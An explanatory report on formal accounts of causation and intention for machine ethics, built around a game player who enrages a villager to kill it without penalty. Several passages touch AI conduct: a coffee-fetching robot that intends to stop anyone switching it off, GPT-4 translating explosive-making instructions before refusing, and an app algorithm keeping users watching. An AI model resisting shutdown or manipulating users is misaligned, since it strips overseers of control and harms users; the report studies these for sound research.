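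In the spell case, let *S*, *A*, *K* and *D* stand for the spell, the attack, the killing and the death, each equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Under the definition, whether the spell led to the death depends on what the player would have done if the villager had stayed peaceful.

| | Player who would kill anyway | Player who kills only when unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | *A* = *S* | *A* = *S* |
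| Killing | *K* = 1 | *K* = *A* |
| Death | *D* = *K* | *D* = *K* |
| Death if there had been no spell | *D* = 1 | *D* = 0 |
| Is the spell a cause of the death? | No | Yes |
| Is the spell a cause of "killed while attacking"? | Yes | Yes |

When the model includes the player's rule "kill only when unpunished", removing the spell removes the attack, the killing and the death, so the spell is a cause of the death itself. But a program can't infer this rule from the history, because the two players do the same things. The last row doesn't depend on the rule. Without the spell there would have been no attack, so the villager could not have been killed while attacking. Tracing the justification therefore works even when nobody knows what the player would otherwise have done.

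The equation *K* = *A* also holds for a prankster who casts the spell for fun and kills only when attacked. The spell is still a cause of the death, so the definition does not show whether the player planned the killing.

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, regard this dependence on the model as the most severe problem with the Halpern-Pearl definition. In one of their examples, a robot's goal is to hold either of two objects, and it picks up one and then the other. If the model ignores the order, the two pickups count as a cause only together. A modeller can get the answer that the first pickup achieved the goal by adding variables for which pickup succeeded, but Liu and Belle object that this practically writes the answer into the model. The situation calculus avoids this difficulty by recording the order of acts automatically, but the modeller still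 influences the result by deciding whether an insult is a precondition of an attack.

### Why links cannot simply be added end to end

An investigator might find the causes of an outcome, then the causes of those causes, and count them all as causes of the outcome. This method assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third.

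A well-known counterexample to the idea that causation is transitive, which *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) credits to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, involves a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival, because the hiker would have been safe without it. The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same result, since removing the boulder leaves the hiker alive whether or not we hold the ducking fixed. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and Pearl accepted that causation on their definition is not transitive. They also discussed a proposal by the philosopher Ned Hall, who distinguished production, in which one event brings about another, from dependence, in which one event would not have happened without another.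 On this proposal, only production is transitive.

The backward search avoids the mistake about the boulder, but for a different reason. The hiker was alive throughout, so no act changed "the hiker is alive" from false to true. Batusov and Soutchanski have a separate category, maintenance causes, for acts such as ducking that protect an existing condition from a threat.

But the search produces a similar oddity in an example from Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, in which a power plant's cooling system fails, someone repairs it, and it fails again. The system had to be working before it could fail a second time. The repair made it work, and the repair was possible only because of the first failure. The chain traced back from "the cooling system has failed" therefore contains both failures and the repair. Yet without the repair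 the system would have stayed broken, and without the first failure the second would have broken it anyway. A morality system that penalised everyone in the chain would penalise the person who repaired the cooling system.

Chains also run back too far. If the player had to buy the spell before casting it, the merchant's sale is part of the chain that led to the killing of an attacking villager. If the merchant had to travel to the town, so is that journey. A program needs some rule for how far back to trace the chain.

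*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) describes a programming language for drawing and analysing causal diagrams. A simple backward search in it identified the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival. The remedy was to label some events as actions and stop the search at the first action reached, which is the ducking. This works for the hiker but fails for the spell case, where the first action reached is the killing. Under this rule, the program would not reach the spell even if it started from "killed while attacking".

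Another approach keeps the early causes but gives them less weight. Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a chain in which someone lights a match on a ship, a cask of rum catches fire, the ship burns, the insurer suffers a heavy loss, and an executive of the insurer commits suicide. The match counts as a cause of the suicide, but a weaker one than the financial loss, because it leads to the suicide only under more unusual conditions. Similarly, the merchant who sold the spell could stay in the chain with little weight. But the program would need information about what is normal, and a player who often uses the trick might make it look normal.

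Another option is to collect candidates with the backward search, then use the Halpern-Pearl conditions to test each one against the original outcome. In the power plant case, this removes the repair and the first failure, because neither affects whether the system ends up broken. In the spell case, it keeps the spell, provided that the outcome is "killed while attacking". It also keeps the merchant if the player had no other way to get the spell. The merchant did contribute, but can be excused because they did not know what the player would do with the spell.

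### Could anyone have avoided the outcome?

In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) built a stopping rule into the definition of causal links. They used the event calculus, which describes acts by their preconditions and effects, as the situation calculus does, but records when each act happens. They distinguished automatic events, which happen whenever their preconditions hold, from volitions, which also require an agent to choose. Volitions include omissions, such as not turning off an oven.

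An event *causes* an automatic event by making its preconditions true, but only *enables* a volition. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's act and Pat causes the harm. Berreby and colleagues distinguish the two because they think nobody can be fully causally responsible for the choices of others, a question that needs its own discussion. An event can also *prevent* an automatic event or *exclude* a volition by removing a precondition. Causing passes along a chain of automatic events, but Berreby and colleagues do not let enabling pass any further because deciding how it should would require more philosophical commitments.

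In the luring case, the player causes the ghouls' deaths if the designer classifies the creatures as attacking automatically whenever prey is near. If the designer classifies them as agents who choose, the player only enables the attack. In the spell case, the villager's rage makes the attack automatic, so the spell causes it. The causal chain from the spell stops at the killing because the killing is a volition. But the player who cast the spell also chose to kill, so the argument about other people's choices does not apply. This case requires a model that handles sets of volitions by a single agent, an extension Berreby and colleagues planned. Until then, a program can find the spell by tracing the causes of "the villager was attacking" as a separate outcome.

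After finding a link, the program runs alternative versions of the story to learn how much the act mattered. It asks four questions:

- Would the outcome have failed to occur if the agent had chosen differently and everyone else had kept to their choices where possible?
- Was there any other way for the outcome to come about?
- Without the act, was the outcome avoidable at all?
- Did the act make the outcome unavoidable?

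Berreby and colleagues illustrate the last question with a cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can come in to turn it off. A fire starts. A second cook also leaves an oven lit but expects the next baker to turn it off, and the baker doesn't arrive. Only the first cook made the fire unavoidable, so the first cook is more responsible.

If nobody could save the ghouls once the creatures were in the den, the luring made an avoidable outcome unavoidable, which Berreby and colleagues think strengthens responsibility. The spell strengthens it less because the player could still run away after casting it, so the death was avoidable both before and after the spell.

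Answering any question except the first can take a lot of computation, because the program has to consider every possible combination of choices. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices give 2²⁰, or about a million, different stories.

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), by the same authors, had argued that a program should work out causal links from general rules. It criticised an earlier program for the trolley problem whose programmers had marked each killing as intentional or unintentional by hand. Such a program needs new rules for every new case, even when the cases have much in common. Oblivion's hand-written rule for summoned creatures has the same weakness.

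### When several causes are each enough

The but-for test also fails when two causes operate together and each is sufficient for the harm. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes two factories upstream of a village, one making loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines. Because the medicine factory's own treatment plant has broken down, the waste from either factory is enough to make the village's drinking water untreatable. If both start production at the same time, neither passes the but-for test, because the village would have lost its water anyway.

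Sarmiento and colleagues use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985. An event is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome. Each factory's production belongs to such a set, so both are causes. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, its waste ruins the water before the other factory's waste arrives, so only the loudspeaker factory's production is a cause. By the same reasoning, if two players each led a deadly pack of creatures into the ghouls' den at the same moment, neither could deny causing the harm by pointing to the other.

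Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the two factories are jointly a cause, and each is part of it. Sarmiento and colleagues object that the definition relies on combinations of events that could not really occur, such as Billy's rock failing to hit a bottle that nothing else has broken. They want the causal part of a judgement to rely only on what happened. Wright divided the legal inquiry into three stages: whether the conduct was wrongful, whether it contributed to the injury, and whether other causes reduce or cancel liability for it. He considers only the second purely factual. A morality system could separate these questions in the same way, so designers who disagree about values could still share one record of causes.

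Sarmiento and colleagues also disagree with Batusov and Soutchanski about a circuit inspired by Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. A person strapped to electrodes receives a shock when the power is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. Switch 1 starts closed, but one person opens it at the same moment as another closes switch 2. Then a third person closes switch 3 while a fourth turns on the power. According to Sarmiento and colleagues, Batusov and Soutchanski's definition would count the initial state of switch 1 as an achievement cause, although that switch was open when the shock came, and closing switch 2 only as a maintenance cause. Under their own definition, the causes are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power.

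This matters for any condition that someone prolongs. Suppose an enemy of the villager casts a rage spell, and the player casts another just before it wears off. The villager stays enraged throughout, so a search for the act that started the rage finds only the enemy's spell. The NESS definition would identify the player's spell only if the program recorded the effects of the two spells as separate facts, just as the circuit has separate switches.

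Sarmiento and colleagues' chains, like Berreby and colleagues', end at an act that someone chose, so their program would also have to trace back separately from the villager's attack to reach the spell.

### Chance, gradual change and counterfactuals

The methods described so far assume that each act has a fixed effect. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) lets the environment determine the result. It distinguishes acts that "certainly" caused an outcome, however the environment responded, from acts that "possibly" did. In its example, a robot that enters a risky location may or may not become vulnerable. If the robot passes through two risky locations and turns out to be vulnerable, the move into the second is only a possible cause, because the robot may already have become vulnerable in the first. An earlier version of the work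 checked every possible history, and ten acts with two possible results each give 1,024 histories. The newer version extends regression to avoid this. The distinction matters for a morality system that has a record of the player's acts but not of their results, though a game engine normally has both.

Gradual harms raise a different problem, because the last act before an outcome may have nothing to do with it. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles give the example of a reactor that starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, and the temperature starts rising by 35 degrees a second. The cooling system fails at 15 seconds, when the temperature is 300 degrees, and the rate increases to 100 degrees a second. Someone measures the radiation at 20 seconds, and the temperature passes 1,000 degrees at 22. The measurement is the last act before that, but their definition correctly identifies the primary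 cause as the cooling failure, which started the final rate of heating.

The cooling failure is called "primary" only because it came later, not because it was more important. Both events were necessary, since the reactor would have reached only 685 degrees by 26 seconds without the cooling failure and only 555 without the rupture. Deaths by poison or drowning, which Oblivion does not count as murder, are gradual in the same way. A program that blamed the last person to act before a poisoned villager died might blame someone who had only greeted the villager.

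Khan, Mehmood and Zilles also connect their definition to what would have happened without the cause. They replace the cause, and any other acts that would have produced the outcome in its place, with acts that do nothing. They prove that either the outcome no longer occurs or the rest of the history becomes impossible. This corrects the but-for test without requiring a choice of which variables to hold fixed.

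Liu and Belle offer a simpler counterfactual definition. They look for the shortest opening stretch of the history such that the outcome holds for good afterwards and, if the stretch were removed, the acts still possible would not produce the outcome. This stretch always contains the whole achievement causal chain, but it can contain many other acts. For the hacked car, it is the entire history, including the irrelevant turn at J. For the spell case, it includes the spell even when the outcome is simply "the villager is dead", but if the player had bought a loaf of bread on the way, it would include that purchase too.

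## When are the linked acts part of one plan?

A morality system that only traces causes cannot distinguish a player who planned a killing from a prankster who kills only when attacked. It also needs a definition of intention that a program can apply.

Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno defended the honest negotiator using the simple definition of intention, which equates the intention behind an act with the act's most likely consequences, given the agent's beliefs. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's wishes, but they concede that the observer must still know its beliefs, which are no easier to see.

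But people often foresee results they do not intend. Suppose a player in Fallout 3 is running from hostile creatures, and the only way out is through the ghouls' den. The player knows the creatures will probably kill the ghouls. Under the definition, this player intends the deaths just as much as someone who led the creatures there on purpose.

The definition also misses ends that take several steps. When the player casts the Frenzy spell, an observer can't call the later choice to kill likely without already suspecting the plan. Ends that are unlikely to be achieved cause a similar problem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot surgeon whose patient will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. The most likely consequence of operating is death, yet the robot operates to save the patient.

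### If the outcome were settled anyway

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention by asking whether the agent would still have acted if the act had made no difference to the outcome. If the ghouls had been certain to die anyway, the fleeing player would still have run through the den, but the other player would not have lured the creatures.

To make this precise, they assume that the agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work and a number, called a utility, to each possible result. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected utility. Write *U*(*a*) for the expected utility of act *a*. Write *U*(*b*; *X*) for the expected utility of doing *b* instead, when the outcomes in the set *X* are fixed at the values *a* would have given them. An agent who does *a* intends to affect an outcome if it belongs to some set *X* that meets two conditions:

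1. *U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*b*; *X*) for at least one act *b* in a reference set of alternatives.
2. No smaller set inside *X* meets condition 1.

Condition 1 means that once the outcomes in *X* are settled, some other act is at least as good. Condition 2, the minimality condition, keeps side effects out of *X*. In one example, a man plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. He gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's. If Rufus were going to die anyway, the man would have no reason to plant the bomb. The same is true if both were going to die anyway, but because Rufus's death is enough by itself, Condition 2 excludes Sibella's from *X*.

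Now suppose he gains 50 from each death. If only one death were settled, he would still plant the bomb to get the other 50. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both were settled, so he intends both. Settling one outcome at a time would wrongly imply that he intended neither, so the definition uses sets of outcomes.

These conditions show what an agent is trying to affect, but not which result it intends. A surgeon tries to affect whether the patient lives, but the patient may die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent intends the best result it considers possible. They note that people usually say "hopes" rather than "intends" when that result is unlikely, as when someone buys a lottery ticket.

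The malicious negotiator in the settlement case, who brokers peace hoping for a massacre, has this kind of hope. Suppose he thinks a massacre has a 5% chance if there is an agreement and no chance otherwise. He values a massacre at 100 and negotiating itself at −1, so negotiating is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to him, and staying at home is worth 0. If the chance were 5% whatever he did, staying at home would be worth 5, and he would not negotiate. He negotiates because it makes a massacre possible, so he intends the massacre even though he expects peace. Thomson and Scanlon disagree with the plan view about whether this intention makes the negotiation impermissible.

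The choice of reference set can change which outcomes an agent counts as intending. In another example, a man can take either of two jobs that pay $1,000, one that would impress his girlfriend and one that would please his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing her 3, pleasing them 2, and working −1. He takes the job that impresses her. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right comparison. They suggest that the reference set include a default act, such as doing nothing, and sometimes the act that society regards as moral.

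### The spell case in numbers

Suppose the villager's death is worth 10 to the player, the penalty for an unprovoked killing is 20, and casting the spell subtracts 1. Doing nothing is worth 0, killing the villager outright is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and the spell trick is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the player chooses the trick.

We can treat the whole trick as a single choice. The table shows what the two alternatives would be worth if part of the result were settled in advance.

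| Settled in advance | Doing nothing | Killing outright |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −10 |
| The villager dies | 10 | −10 |
| The villager attacks | 0 | 10 |

The player intends an outcome if an alternative would be worth at least 9 with that outcome already guaranteed. If the villager were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, so the player intends the death.

The attack is clearly part of the scheme, because it excuses the killing. But if the reference set contains only doing nothing, then on this model the player intends the death and not the attack. Settling only the attack does not help, because the villager attacks, the player does nothing, and the result is worth 0. Settling both the attack and the death would make doing nothing worth 10, but settling the death alone already does that, so the minimality condition removes the attack.

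The answer changes if we model the killing as a response to the attack. The player now chooses only whether to cast the spell, and will kill the villager if attacked. If the attack were going to happen anyway, a player who had not cast the spell would kill without penalty and gain 10. This is more than 9, so the player intends the attack as well as the death.

Adding "kill outright" to the reference set gives the same result without splitting up the choice. Once the villager is attacking, killing outright is worth 10 because the penalty no longer applies (last row of the table). Killing outright is a better comparison here than doing nothing, because the spell's only advantage over a sword is that it avoids the penalty.

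Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example. A rescuer can either save George or save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, and chooses to save George. Compared only with doing nothing, the rescuer intends just to save George. Once the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, the rescuer intends to spare the shoes as well. Designers who want to catch manufactured excuses should therefore include in the reference set the plain, punishable way of reaching the same end.

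The definition can also distinguish the planner from the prankster. Suppose the prankster values the brawl at 5 and is indifferent to the death, and casting the spell again lowers the total by 1, so the prank is worth 4. If the villager were going to attack anyway, not casting would be worth 5, which is better than 4. If the villager were going to die anyway, not casting would still be worth 0, which is worse than 4. The prankster therefore intends the attack but not the death. This result depends on utilities invented for the example, and a real system would have to estimate them from what the agent does.

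### Means and side effects

The trolley problem shows how the definition separates means from side effects. An agent diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. The agent would have diverted it even if that person could have survived, so the death is a side effect. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main line before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. The agent intends this collision because it saves the five.

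Whether the agent in the loop case also intends the death depends on the model's variables. If being hit and dying are separate variables, the agent intends the person to be hit but not to die. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine hitting the person without killing them. A designer can therefore make an agent look more innocent just by modeling the hit and the death separately.

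Ward and colleagues built on this work to define the intentions of AI systems. On their account, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another act would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. They particularly wanted to capture instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it finishes. If any of these were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them. But a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows it will burn.

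Their formal definition compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each circumstance. This helps with the spell case, where one alternative policy is "never cast the spell, but kill the villager if attacked". That policy is normally worth 0, because a peaceful villager does not attack. If the attack were guaranteed, the policy would be worth 10, so by this definition the player intends the attack. The definition covers only one decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. It does not cover an agent who casts the spell for fun and decides to kill halfway through, because that takes two decisions. They leave such cases to future work.

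Ward and colleagues also corrected a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. Suppose a video app's algorithm tries to keep a user watching. The best result for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Because the earlier definition selects the best possible result, it implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep, but not to watch the addictive videos it actually serves. Ward and colleagues instead tie intention to the circumstances in which the agent makes a difference. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats the pursuit of a goal as a matter of degree, and its measure is likewise zero for any goal the system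 cannot affect.

Another of their results gives a program a quick way to rule out some outcomes as unintended. The causal model can be drawn as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to something it values. In the spell case, a path runs from the casting through the attack to the missing penalty. If the player also frightens a passing dog, and nothing the player values depends on the dog, no such path runs through the dog's fright. A path alone doesn't establish intent, so the program must still compare utilities for the outcomes that remain.

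### Testing for intention from behaviour

Observers rarely know an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues propose a test that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. If so, the agent intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent would choose the best policy under any such change to its world and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

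They applied the test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them. On the standard levels, both agents run to the right, much as the planner and the prankster both cast the spell.

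They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana" once it had succeeded. This test resembles the spell trick more than their others do, because the model pursued one result only to make another possible.

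The test gave a more doubtful result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added a sentence naming the explosive and saying they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have led GPT-4 to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the user already knew how to make the explosive.

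Even an irrelevant sentence can change what a language model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), interrupting a model's reasoning with a neutral sentence that named no action changed the model's preferred action in 9.6% of cases. A test for intention therefore needs a control, to show that settling the outcome changes behaviour more often than an irrelevant remark does. The "apple" conversation is such a control, and the heart-attack and translation tests need one too.

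Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded replies are different actions. Ward and colleagues counted a change if the meaning was different. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing text piece by piece is often inadequate for these agents because their actions are implicit in what they write. The researchers instead compare high-level features of the action.

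A single comparison may also be inconclusive. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method with separate thresholds for "intentional" and "non-intentional". If an agent's score falls between the two, the method generates alternative scenarios and combines the evidence from all of them.

In the spell case, a game engine could run the behavioural test on a computer-controlled character. It could restore the world to the moment before the spell and arrange for the villager to die of an illness that night. A planner should then no longer cast the spell, but a prankster still should. The illness has to act slowly because the spell can't be cast on a corpse. The engine can't rewind a human player, who would remember the first attempt.

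### Commitments that last

The utility-based definitions describe what an agent prefers at the moment of choosing. But a plan may last for days, and the agent may meet obstacles and change methods. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) formalized Bratman's idea of intention as commitment in logic by specifying when an agent may give up a goal. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses their definition of intent.

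The central notion is a persistent goal. In the version given by Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, an agent has a persistent goal if it

- believes that the goal has not yet been achieved;
- wants it to be achieved at some point;
- continues to want this until it believes that the goal has been achieved, that it never will be, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone.

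To intend an act is to have the persistent goal of having done it, while believing throughout that one was doing it.

One persistent goal can be the reason for another, and this links the steps of the spell trick. The player is committed to the villager's death and therefore to provoking an attack. If the villager resists the spell, the player tries again or finds another way to start a fight. If a guard kills the villager first, the player drops both goals. An observer can learn more from this history than from a single casting, because it shows what made the player persist and stop.

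Commitment also distinguishes an agent's ends from side effects. If the player expects the brawl to frighten a merchant but would not try again if the merchant stayed calm, the fright is a side effect. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, shows that on Cohen and Levesque's theory an agent can have a persistent goal and believe that achieving it will have some further effect without being committed to that effect. The distinction is incomplete because a commitment to one statement extends to every logically equivalent one. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) classes even this as a form of the side-effect problem. This matters little in the spell case because the merchant's fright is not logically equivalent to the villager's death.

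Munindar Singh raised objections that matter more here. As Creel explains, a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true. An agent that has just performed an act believes it has done so, and therefore can't intend to repeat it immediately. A player whose first spell failed could not intend to cast the second. Creel solves this by including the expected result in the intention. The player has already cast the spell, but has not yet cast it *and enraged the villager*, so that goal is still open.

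Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that Cohen and Levesque's logic leaves out utilities and what would have happened otherwise. But the logic does describe how a plan survives setbacks, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does not cover. Creel points out that Cohen and Levesque meant the logic as a specification for building agents, not as a way for agents to reason about one another's minds. It is therefore most useful for judging a machine that stores its goals explicitly, because a morality system could then check whether the machine recorded the attack as a subgoal of the killing.

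### When a plan comes true by accident

An agent may want an outcome, plan to bring it about, and then cause it by accident. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis sets out by car to kill his uncle. On the way, thinking about his plan agitates him so much that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. A program that checked only whether Louis wanted his uncle dead and whether his plan led to the death would wrongly conclude that he had carried out the plan.

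The formal definitions avoid this mistake in different ways. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require that the agent intended the act itself, meaning that no alternative had a higher expected utility. The pedestrian was almost certainly a stranger, so Louis would have preferred to stay on the road. Ward and colleagues judge intention by Louis's own model of the world, in which the pedestrian and the uncle are different people. On the persistent-goal account, Louis was committed to killing his uncle knowingly, but he did not know he was doing it.

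Donald Davidson described a climber who realises he could save himself by letting go of the rope holding his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an act as intended only if the agent could have done something else, and they reply that the climber had no alternative at that moment. Their definition correctly implies that he did not intend to let go, but someone has to decide that he had lost control before applying it.

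Philosophers call such routes deviant causal chains, and some are harder to exclude. Sara Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law* describes a gunman who shoots at a victim and misses. The noise startles a herd of water buffalo, which trample the victim to death. Unlike Louis, the gunman meant to do what he did, and he did it in order to kill. The shot also caused the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an intended outcome depends on what the agent believed and wanted before acting, so it does not require the outcome to come about in the expected way.

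The spell trick could also go wrong this way. Suppose the enraged villager charges at the player, slips off a bridge and dies. The spell caused the death and the player wanted it, but the player had planned to use a sword. To detect this, a program could compare the achievement causal chain with the steps the player expected. It would need some tolerance, since no plan specifies every detail. A villager who attacks with a knife instead of fists, for example, should not count as a departure from the plan. Philosophers have not agreed on how much deviation is too much. Bernstein argues that these cases show that several key legal concepts are underspecified, and Yukun Chen was still examining proposed solutions in 2025.

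A morality system can make some judgements without an answer. The player on the bridge cast the spell as a step in a plan to kill, and that is true however the villager died. Louis was likewise driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The accident affects whether the death completed the plan, and perhaps how much blame the agent deserves for it, but the earlier steps were already part of a plan to kill.

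## How can a hidden goal be inferred from what an agent does?

Definitions of intention refer to what an agent wants and believes, which an observer cannot see. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by rerunning a situation with the outcome fixed in advance, but nobody can rerun a real car crash or a death in hospital. Usually the observer has only the history and must work out which goal best explains it.

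### Planning in reverse

People make such inferences constantly. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, describe a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she changed her mind about where to go, or perhaps she had just posted a letter and was hurrying to her next errand. They explain these guesses by a principle of rationality, the expectation that agents choose fairly efficient ways to reach their goals, given their beliefs. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with the acts and works back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

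P(goal | acts) ∝ P(acts | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the acts. P(acts | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way, and it comes from a model of planning. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, a straight step carries a penalty of 1, a diagonal step √2, and standing still 1, so dawdling lowers the likelihood under every goal. The simulated agents usually take the route with the lowest total penalty but sometimes stray. In three experiments, people watched such agents and judged where they were heading or predicted what they would do next. Baker and colleagues concluded that people's judgements came close to rational inference of this kind. They also compared models in which goals can change along the way or include subgoals.

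A single act often fits several goals. In one example, a chef who sends a cook for two eggs may be making a frittata, a soufflé or both. A player who casts the Frenzy spell may want to cause a death or only a brawl.

In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned the idea into a calculation that ordinary planning software can carry out. For each candidate goal *G*, the software finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed acts *O* and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the two costs is

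Δ = cost(*G* with *O*) − cost(*G* without *O*)

and the likelihood of the acts is

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is a positive number that represents how reliably the agent prefers cheaper plans. If the acts are a detour on the way to the goal, Δ is positive and the likelihood is below one half. If the agent could not reach the goal without them, the likelihood is 1.

Suppose a player in the luring case runs through the ghouls' den with hostile creatures behind them. The route through the den takes 16 steps, and β is 0.5.

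| Player's goal | Cheapest plan without the den | Δ | Likelihood of running through the den |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape, with a tunnel nearby | 10 steps | 6 | 5% |
| Escape, with no other way out | None | −∞ | 100% |
| Get the creatures into the den | None | −∞ | 100% |

If there is a tunnel nearby, a player who wants the ghouls dead is about 21 times more likely to make the run than one who wants to escape. Without a tunnel, the run is no evidence of which goal the player has. The observer therefore has to know both the map and whether the player knew about the tunnel. Ramírez and Geffner's method assumes that the agent and the observer both know the starting situation completely, and that each act has a fixed effect.

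They tested the method on problems where the agent's goal was hidden. In one, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. Using the best possible plans and a tenth of the agent's acts, the method narrowed the 20 words to six on average, and the right word was always among them. With half of the acts, about two words remained. In a problem about detecting intruders, 30% of the acts was enough to narrow 15 possible goals to barely more than one. Faster software that used the first plan it found did worse on the word problem. Given half of the acts, it missed the right word in nearly half of the cases.

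The observer also has to supply the list of goals, and a badly worded goal can reverse the result. If the goal is "the villager is dead", seeing the Frenzy spell makes that goal less likely, because a sword would be quicker. Adding "and I have not been penalized" to the goal rules out the sword, and the spell may then be the most efficient plan. A system meant to detect rule evasion must therefore include the evasion in the goals it considers.

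### How close the agent came to the worst it could do

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, begin with one suspected outcome instead of a list of goals. They compare the probability of the outcome under the agent's actual way of behaving, *P*, with the lowest and highest probabilities it could have produced:

ρ = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

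They call ρ the intention quotient. It is 0 if the agent did everything possible to avoid the outcome and 1 if it did everything possible to bring it about. The denominator, *P*max − *P*min, is the agent's scope of agency, or how much influence it had. When the scope is small, the quotient is weak evidence. To judge a whole sequence of events, they average the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

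In their test case, a simulated car hit a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the car's view. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence that the car acted intentionally and one of at most 0.25 as evidence that it did not, but only if the average scope was at least 0.5. For the collision, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so they could not draw a conclusion. They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there, and applied the method to three driving programs.

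| Driving program | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None reached |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The original collision gave hardly any basis for telling the three programs apart. The variations separated them because some gave a driver more control. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, proposes using the quotient to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system causes unintended harm.

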